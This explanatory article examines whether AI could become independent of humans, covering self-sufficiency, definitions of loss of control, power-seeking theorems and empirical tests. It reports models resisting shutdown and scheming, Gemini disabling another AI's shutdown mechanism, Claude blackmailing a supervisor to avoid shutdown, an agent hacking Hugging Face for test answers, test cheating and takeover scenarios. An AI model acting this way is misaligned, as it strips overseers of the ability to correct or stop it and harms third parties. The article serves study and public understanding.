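# Could AI become independent of humans? Real-world power and the loss-of-control argument

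## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that people build, power, repair and pay for. If every human vanished tonight, the computers would run until the electricity failed or enough parts wore out. The AI would then stop too, because today's machines could not keep the power stations running or make new chips without people. This dependence matters because people can withhold what AI needs. Some researchers argue that a capable enough AI could gain enough money, influence and machinery to stop needing people, who would then lose their main means of controlling it.

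### Six premises

The argument has six premises. The evidence for them is of very different kinds, so it pays to keep them apart.

1. AI becomes capable enough to plan and act for long periods in the real world, and to outdo people at the skills by which people hold power.
2. It has reason to seek power, most likely because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.
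3. It can gain money and influence, and with them leverage: the ability to get what one wants because others need what one controls.
4. Machines can take over the physical work that sustains AI, from mining and chip-making to the repair of power lines.
5. People fail to stop this, because they notice too late, cannot agree, or do not want to.
6. The result is bad for people.

How many of these one has to believe depends on the conclusion.

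| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI: AI and its machinery could survive and multiply without people | Capability; machines that do the physical work |
| Loss of control: people cannot direct or stop AI, and have no clear way back | Capability; people fail to stop it; in most versions, a reason to seek power |
| Takeover: AI gains decisive power over human affairs against human wishes | Capability; a reason to seek power; money and influence; people fail to stop it |
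| Extinction of humanity by an AI that means to carry on afterwards | All six, unless people have already built the machinery and the AI has no need to buy it |

AI could become self-sufficient without any motive of its own. Companies might build self-sufficient AI piece by piece because automated mines and factories make money, and it might then do exactly as they ask. An AI could also take over without robots if it could pay, persuade or threaten enough people to do the physical work. The premise about physical work matters only for whether people would keep any bargaining power once an AI had turned against them, and whether the AI could keep running without them.

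People could also give an AI a reason to seek power. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that someone might instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be freer. It also reports that experts disagree about whether human extinction is a plausible outcome. Those who think it implausible argue either that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The first objection is to the premise about capability, and the second is to the premise that people fail to stop the AI. Neither depends on whether machines could do the physical work.

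### When an AI would need nobody

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed the idea of a self-sufficient AI population in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She offered it as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", a label she considers too vague to forecast. The population consists of AI systems and the physical infrastructure they depend on: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. "Indefinitely" means until they reach hard physical limits, which might be the Earth's carrying capacity or might lie in space.

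Just to avoid powering down, Cotra writes, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. They would also have to make more copies of themselves. At first they might fit more copies on the same hardware by making their programs more efficient or by training smaller models to do the work of larger ones. After that, they would have to expand physically by mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing and powering buildings to house the chips. To keep growing, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their industry. They might also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, and all of this would require new science.

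Cotra's definition is stricter than the argument about human leverage requires. An AI population that could keep its existing machines running for fifty years but could not expand would not meet it. Yet a strike by human workers would do that population little harm, and it would have fifty years to work out how to expand.

The definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI could run every stage of its own production, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If those people all died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition, because she expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. Once AI can do the work, she argues, AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip them will race to automate, since automated production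 will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If she is wrong about how firms will behave, AI could be capable of self-sufficiency for a long time while people's choices kept it dependent.

Dependence also comes in degrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become fully self-sufficient within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take far longer. Both accept that weaker milestones would come first. Cotra's example is an AI population that needs only a thousand or so unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directs. Lee agrees that something similar could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people,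 because the odd jobs machines can't do are scattered across the world's mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces.

The argument about leverage depends more on the difference between those two numbers than on when the last human job disappears. A few thousand interchangeable workers have little to bargain with, since an AI could replace any who refused, but tens of millions have much more if they can act together. So people's leverage over AI could weaken well before AI met Cotra's definition, perhaps without anyone being sure of it. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining humans are.

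### What it means to lose control

Losing control has no agreed definition, and whether it has already happened depends on the definition used. In the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

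Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared the Code's definition with the 2025 edition of the safety report, which used the wording "no clear path to regaining control". They say the Code's definition arguably covers things that have already happened. When a model cheats to get a high score on a test, its user is not reliably directing it. In another case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Users could still regain control in both cases, so neither comes close to meeting the safety report's definition. Stix and colleagues also found that the 2025 wording left unclear whether loss of control includes cases where people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

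That change bears directly on self-sufficiency. If an AI still needs human labour, people have at least one painful way to regain control, which is to withhold that labour. Doing so might wreck much of their own economy, and under the new wording that would already be loss of control. If the AI is self-sufficient, people do not have this option.

Loss of control can be defined as a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems, and have no clear way to regain those abilities. The first part of this definition comes from the Code and the second from the safety report. Bengio and colleagues consider only what they call active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control lapses. This overlaps with what other writers call gradual disempowerment.

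Other researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, also uses a scale. At its Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually more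 often than all at once.

Scales of this kind help officials decide what to prepare for, but the Apollo one cannot show a mild but permanent loss of control. Its two axes are supposed to be severity and persistence, but the scenarios gave so little detail about persistence that the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. They also left out human disempowerment and any outcome that was not harmful. An AI that governed people forever and kept them comfortable therefore has no obvious place on the scale, though most people would consider that a complete loss of control.

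The safety report also has a gap, at least for this argument. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and evading oversight, but none is the ability to mine, manufacture or repair anything. The closest is "autonomous replication", which means that an AI could create or maintain copies of itself, for instance by moving its own code onto new hardware. Cotra's AIs also copy themselves, but they have to make the hardware too. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, but it reflects that researchers in the field have thought mostly about how an AI might escape human control, and much less about what would keep it running afterwards.

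### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A dangerous AI may be described as one that people cannot shut down, one that rules them, one that does not need them, or one that harms them. These four descriptions are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true without the others.

Being hard to shut down is different from having power over people. A program that had copied itself onto thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge might be close to impossible to remove, yet it might do no more harm than raising their electricity bills. Conversely, an AI might run a country whose citizens could switch it off at any time but never do, because their hospitals and banks would stop working too.

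AI could also rule without being independent of humans. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them. Many human rulers have likewise depended on others to grow their food. A fully automated industry could meet her definition of self-sufficiency, once it needed no human technicians, and still obey its human owners. AI already does some harm while its operators are fully able to switch it off, and the wiped database is a small example.

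The argument depends most on the link between independence and harm, which is easy to overstate. Cotra reasons that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". Dependence on people therefore rules out a calculated extermination by an AI whose goals require that it, or some successor, outlive them. It gives no protection against an AI that blunders, serves a person bent on mass murder, or has a goal that would be complete before the AI stopped running. Two of the twelve concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected involve engineered pandemics, and a pathogen spreads whether or not anyone is left to run the data centres.

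Even that protection might be temporary. Cotra notes that a misaligned AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. On that path, the AI would take over while it still depended on human labour.

### Butler and Turing

The thought experiment is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler imagined machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection, and he expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He found some comfort in the machines' need for people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. "Were mankind to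 cease," he wrote, "the machines would be as badly off or even worse." He therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that they would treat us kindly, as we on the whole treat our livestock.

Butler thought this comfort would last only until machines developed reproductive organs, and that people might well develop those organs for them, because "man's interest lies in that direction". Cotra's expectation that firms will automate chip production because it is profitable is nearly the same idea, with factories in place of organs. Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

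In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test his inference from dependence to kindness with a mathematical model. AI systems of one family share software and hardware, so a single fault can bring down many of them together. People then help decide which systems to restore. If they favour the ones that have been useful to them, being useful slows a family's growth somewhat in ordinary times but saves it after a breakdown. No machine has to reason about any of this, since the systems that people restore become more common.

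But the effect occurs only if people identify the helpful systems accurately enough and the AI is not too good at restoring itself. In the version of the model where people provide only restoration, selection favours no helpfulness at all once the AI's capacity to repair itself passes a certain level relative to people's capacity to repair it, even if people judge perfectly. In the version where the AI cannot restore itself, it cannot drive humanity to extinction, because its own numbers fall along with ours. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how AI helps and harms people, but they expose a missing step in Butler's reasoning. To be treated well, people must be needed and must also use that position to reward the machines that treat them well.

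In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler expanded the letter into *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that persuades the people of an imaginary country to destroy their machinery. The writer of the treatise fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them, he answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. This is a good answer, but with it he concedes that machines depend on people, since clover would die out without the bees. He admits that machines have only the germ of a true reproductive system so far, but says that they acquired the germs of a mouth and stomach only recently and may make another such stride.

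In the last chapter, *The Machines*, the writer rejects the comforting argument of 1863. He now attributes it to complacent people who think man has nothing to fear "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". He also notes that the dependence is mutual. Steam power has allowed the population to grow so much that suddenly withdrawing it would cause a general collapse. An opponent in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs, and man a "machinate mammal", so there is no rival race to fear. That reply works better for a spade, which does nothing until someone picks it up, than for a system that makes plans and carries them out while its owner is asleep. Butler was a satirist, and some reviewers took the machine chapters for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd, so it would be a mistake to read them as a forecast.

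The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. His reasons concerned only the machines' minds. They could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and there would be no question of their dying. In Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), by contrast, machines fell ill, needed feeding and died. Turing gave no reason why a machine that could outthink people would want power over them.

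## Why an AI might seek power

Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any long-term aim. An AI with almost any such aim would therefore have some reason to acquire money and computing power and to avoid shutdown, even if it did not want power for its own sake. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014.

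### Common means to different ends

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about what people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with widely different final goals will still pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

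Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would stop calculating them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. More hardware would let it calculate more digits, and no number would ever be enough. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* recounts Bostrom's 2014 argument that even this AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. People might be threats, and they are also made of matter that the AI could use. Bostrom hedged many of his claims, but he thought they gave grounds for fearing that the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine was existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

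Staying in existence and keeping one's goals matter most for loss of control, because an AI that pursued them would resist shutdown and correction. Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals is disputed even as a point of logic. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, while Gallow finds that it favours preserving them.

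In his convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will pursue them. The mathematical work is an attempt to justify this inference, and most of the philosophical criticism is aimed at it.

### A theorem about staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a finite set of states, with an agent that moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They asked what the optimal policies for most reward functions have in common.

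An agent might have to choose between shutting down permanently and staying on, which lets it go to any one of three other end states and remain there. The rewards of the four end states, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, it will choose the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so staying on is optimal three times in four. With ninety-nine other end states, staying on would be optimal ninety-nine times in a hundred.

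The agent in this example has no fear of death, and the result does not depend on drawing the rewards at random. Take any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. In six of them the shutdown state gets the 4, and in the other 18 the agent does better to stay on. The theorem generalises this kind of count. Roughly, if one part of the world contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another part, and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger part as favour the smaller. The phrase "tend to" in the paper's title means only this. The theorem does not guarantee a ratio as high as the three to one in this example.

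Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Power in this sense means having a wide choice of futures, and one agent can gain it without another losing it.

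How often an agent stays on depends on how much weight it gives to the future. Suppose the agent in the small case must pass through a waiting state, with its own random reward, before it reaches the three end states. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares that reward with the reward for shutting down, and stays on half the time. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, that share rises towards three-quarters.

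Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends, but a player who survives can choose from thousands of long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes therefore favour survival, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring.

The theorem does not show that such an agent would take anything from others, and the small case includes no other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

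### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real AI follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result beyond optimal policies to a range of decision-makers, including ones that choose partly at random. Someone could redirect any of these decision-makers towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. In the small case, an agent that picked its end state by rolling a four-sided die would also stay on three times in four.

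Turner came to doubt a different step, the paper's assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. A footnote in a later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* says this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess, and false in others. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This need not give the model the goal of scoring highly, or any single goal, so counting reward functions does not count the goals that training might produce. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety, although he stands by the mathematics. He has also argued that no fact about the range of possible plans can show that an AI will choose a dangerous one, since that depends on how the AI chooses.

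In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that they assume training fixes how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that all the remaining possibilities are equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favours shutting down, there is another that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent with this second reward function would carry on. Each further state of this kind adds another reward function that favours carrying on, so those that favour shutdown become a small minority.

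Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely. If a model has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, he argues, it is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training. Today's models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that trained agents will almost certainly avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. But it doesn't establish which lessons a model has generalised, and a model that has learned never to leave a task unfinished will apply that to new cases too.

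*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. In the small case, nine such states alongside the three ordinary end states would make Dreamland optimal three times in four. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, then developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, but then the prediction depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of states.

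Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would lead it to avoid shutdown. Those rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. So the theorem shows why an agent with carelessly chosen long-term goals would probably avoid shutdown, but how careless training is remains an empirical question.

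### Why an agent might leave power alone

Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad would find money useful too, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says the argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is much stronger than the claim that power is useful, and stronger than the claim that agents will sometimes seek it.

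Gallow tests the thesis by granting that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, and treats its desires as a random sample from all possible desires. For any single choice between two acts, those desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. With more than two options the odds can differ, but in a realistic one-off decision among n options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being favoured. With three options, that is at least 25 per cent. Gallow allows the agent to care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so an AI that wants digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer the world.

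Gallow does find that random desires are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires, and acts that give it more choices later. The bias towards later choices makes staying on optimal three times in four in the small case. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. He suggests that for a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying. As Thorstad notes, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance because fewer agents would be left to interact with.

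These results weaken the claim that an AI would seek power by default, but they offer limited reassurance. A one-in-four chance that a superintelligent agent would choose to disempower humanity would be intolerable, and nobody thinks that training draws goals at random. Gallow concludes that the dangers call for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may predict little because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, such as the AI in the takeover argument. Most people never have a realistic chance to rule the world, so their restraint is weak evidence of how an agent with that chance would behave.

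Thorstad may also ask for more than the argument needs. In the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has put a probability on each step, only some misaligned systems have to seek power over people. If developers deploy many different systems, the argument can hold even if most of them do not. But it still needs a reason to expect that any of them will, so Thorstad's demand for evidence about goals still applies.

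### What kind of goal would do it

Bostrom's argument works best for goals that are long-term and wide in scope, and it works only if nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the gains from taking power. The AI that calculates pi has a goal with no end date and no point at which further resources stop helping. Gallow instead imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. An AI can be misaligned without meeting any of the argument's conditions, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

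Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classic argument tacitly assumes a single-minded AI, whereas real models are psychologically far more complex. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On the adolescence of technology* replies that single-mindedness is a conclusion people have carefully argued for. Suppose an AI has several goals, each of which gains less and less from extra resources. Once the easily satisfied goals have nearly all they can use, almost all the remaining resources go to the goal whose gains shrink most slowly. An AI with a complex set of goals could therefore end up behaving as if it had only one.

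The reply works if every goal is a reason to use more resources, but not if the AI also strongly objects to taking things from people, since that objection may outweigh any number of extra digits of pi. Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, that the agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better by its own standards with the button unpressed. Thorstad answers that a request to shut down is evidence that something is badly wrong, so an agent that cares about what people want would comply, much as his dog will drop something disgusting when told to, although it would rather eat it. This answer applies only to an AI that already cares enough about people's wishes.

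It is less clear whether training produces dangerous goals. Simple systems do learn goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys for their own sake, and another that learned to cut down trees as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new environments. He argues that language models are much less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, since an AI can answer a moral question correctly and still not act on that answer during a long task.

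Developers could also try to train the motive away. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference about how long they keep running, while still collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The training worked, but Thorstad objects that it sacrifices too much performance, because an agent would choose a short run as often as a long one even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. Many companies want AI that keeps working until the job is done, so they would have a commercial reason to avoid this kind of training.

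### What models do when told to shut down

The most comprehensive test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

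*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, notes that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the command from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. One might have expected them to resist less. The study also points out that a model's resistance takes effect only when the surrounding program carries out what the model has written.

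Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action was to request the problem that would shut it down. Even trying to save its answers first counted as a failure. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

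| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each of the last three versions of the test. The team concluded that the models were trying to finish the job and did not know which instruction took priority. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the original test, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Failures were rarer after an advance warning, but 89 per cent of them included this reasoning. The team therefore sees a risk of accidents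 from ambiguous instructions, and little evidence that a model was pursuing its own agenda. It does not rule out a mild preference for survival, and says resistance might return in a modified version of the test.

Palisade's researchers also think that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the resistance, but people still disagree about what this means. One commenter on the DeepMind study argued that "I must stay on to finish my task" is exactly the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and that a clear instruction can outweigh it without removing it. On this view, the reasoning will grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. A researcher on the study replied that narrow reasoning about one task ends when the task does, unlike a general tendency towards self-preservation picked up in training, and that the tests show only the narrow reasoning.

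Narrow reasoning may be enough to cause trouble, because its effects depend on the task. An AI that resists shutdown to finish a maths exercise has that motive for only a few minutes, but one running a company for ten years would have it the whole time, and would have much more reason to gather money and influence. The maths tests did not measure whether a model would gather money or influence unasked, so they provide little evidence about that part of the argument.

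*SchemeArena* (2026) provides more direct evidence about goals. It tests when models scheme, which means covertly pursuing an aim that their overseers would not approve of. When the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal, all four models schemed, at rates from 74 per cent of runs for OpenAI's o1 to 81 per cent for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Because people supplied the goal, the result does not show whether training gives models long-term goals. *SchemeArena* warns that more goal-directed models might infer such goals from much weaker cues.

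Another Google DeepMind team found that the risk of scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team added that businesses almost never stress the goal this way in their prompts. But the same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models even though the prompts did not stress the goal. In one, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a history of friendly interaction with. A drive to finish an assigned task does not obviously explain that. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also have been imitating human loyalty in their training data. None of these explanations is instrumental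 convergence, but an AI that protected other AIs for any of these reasons would still be harder to control.

Blackmail is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In related tests, some models used blackmail when the only trigger was the threat of replacement, and explicit instructions against such behaviour did not reliably stop it. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so they show what models can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

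Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. He does not think the maths tests show that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. The tests involved no significant harm, most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions reduced it. These are good reasons not to treat the figures as a forecast. They give less reassurance about how an AI would behave when a catastrophe was at stake, because testing this with a real catastrophe would be unethical, and an AI might behave differently if it detected that the catastrophe was simulated.

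In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards loosened when an agent running on them left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward, who said the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, agreed that "rogue" is the wrong word if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. But he thought the word did fit behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, which calls for better alignment as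 well as better monitoring. On either reading, the agent gained access that nobody had given it because doing so helped with its task, as the instrumental argument predicts. But it was only after a set of test answers, and an agent with such a limited aim has little use for lasting power over anyone.

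## Earning money and acting through people

An AI that sought lasting power would have to get most of it through people, since it has no body and, for now, few robots to direct. It could sell its work and use the money to hire people. It could persuade or threaten those it could not pay, or become so useful that its customers could hardly manage without it. Many people already run companies from a laptop and never meet their staff, so lacking a body does not rule this out. It is less clear whether AI can do it well, on what scale, and how much power the money would bring.

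### Hundreds of millions of copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposes that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that there could soon be a very large number of copies. His argument does not need a machine far more intelligent than any person, like the one Bostrom imagined, though he thinks such a machine would be dangerous too. He assumes, without arguing for it, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it.

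The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky based his figures on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

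Readers of the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the developer would still have that computing power after training. A company that owned its computers could run copies on them immediately, but one that had spent its whole budget renting them could run none. One reply was that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had succeeded. That seems likely, so the objection affects when the copies could run more than how many there would be.

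The inputs matter more, and two of them, the arrival date and the training compute, now look different. Karnofsky assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and noted that a later date would only make his numbers larger. An earlier date would make them smaller, because developers would have less computing power. On Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI, AI that can do remote work would presumably arrive well before 2036. No developer has yet come close to a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, so if human-level AI arrives soon, training it will have taken much less.

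The cost of running a copy has also become harder to express as one number, because current models can use more or less computing power to reason before they act. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives an idea of the range. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made 93 per cent as much money as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for an eighth of the price. The table shows how much Karnofsky's result changes if training takes a hundredth of the computing power he assumed, or if running a copy takes ten times as much as he assumed.

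| Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | about 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | about 320,000 |

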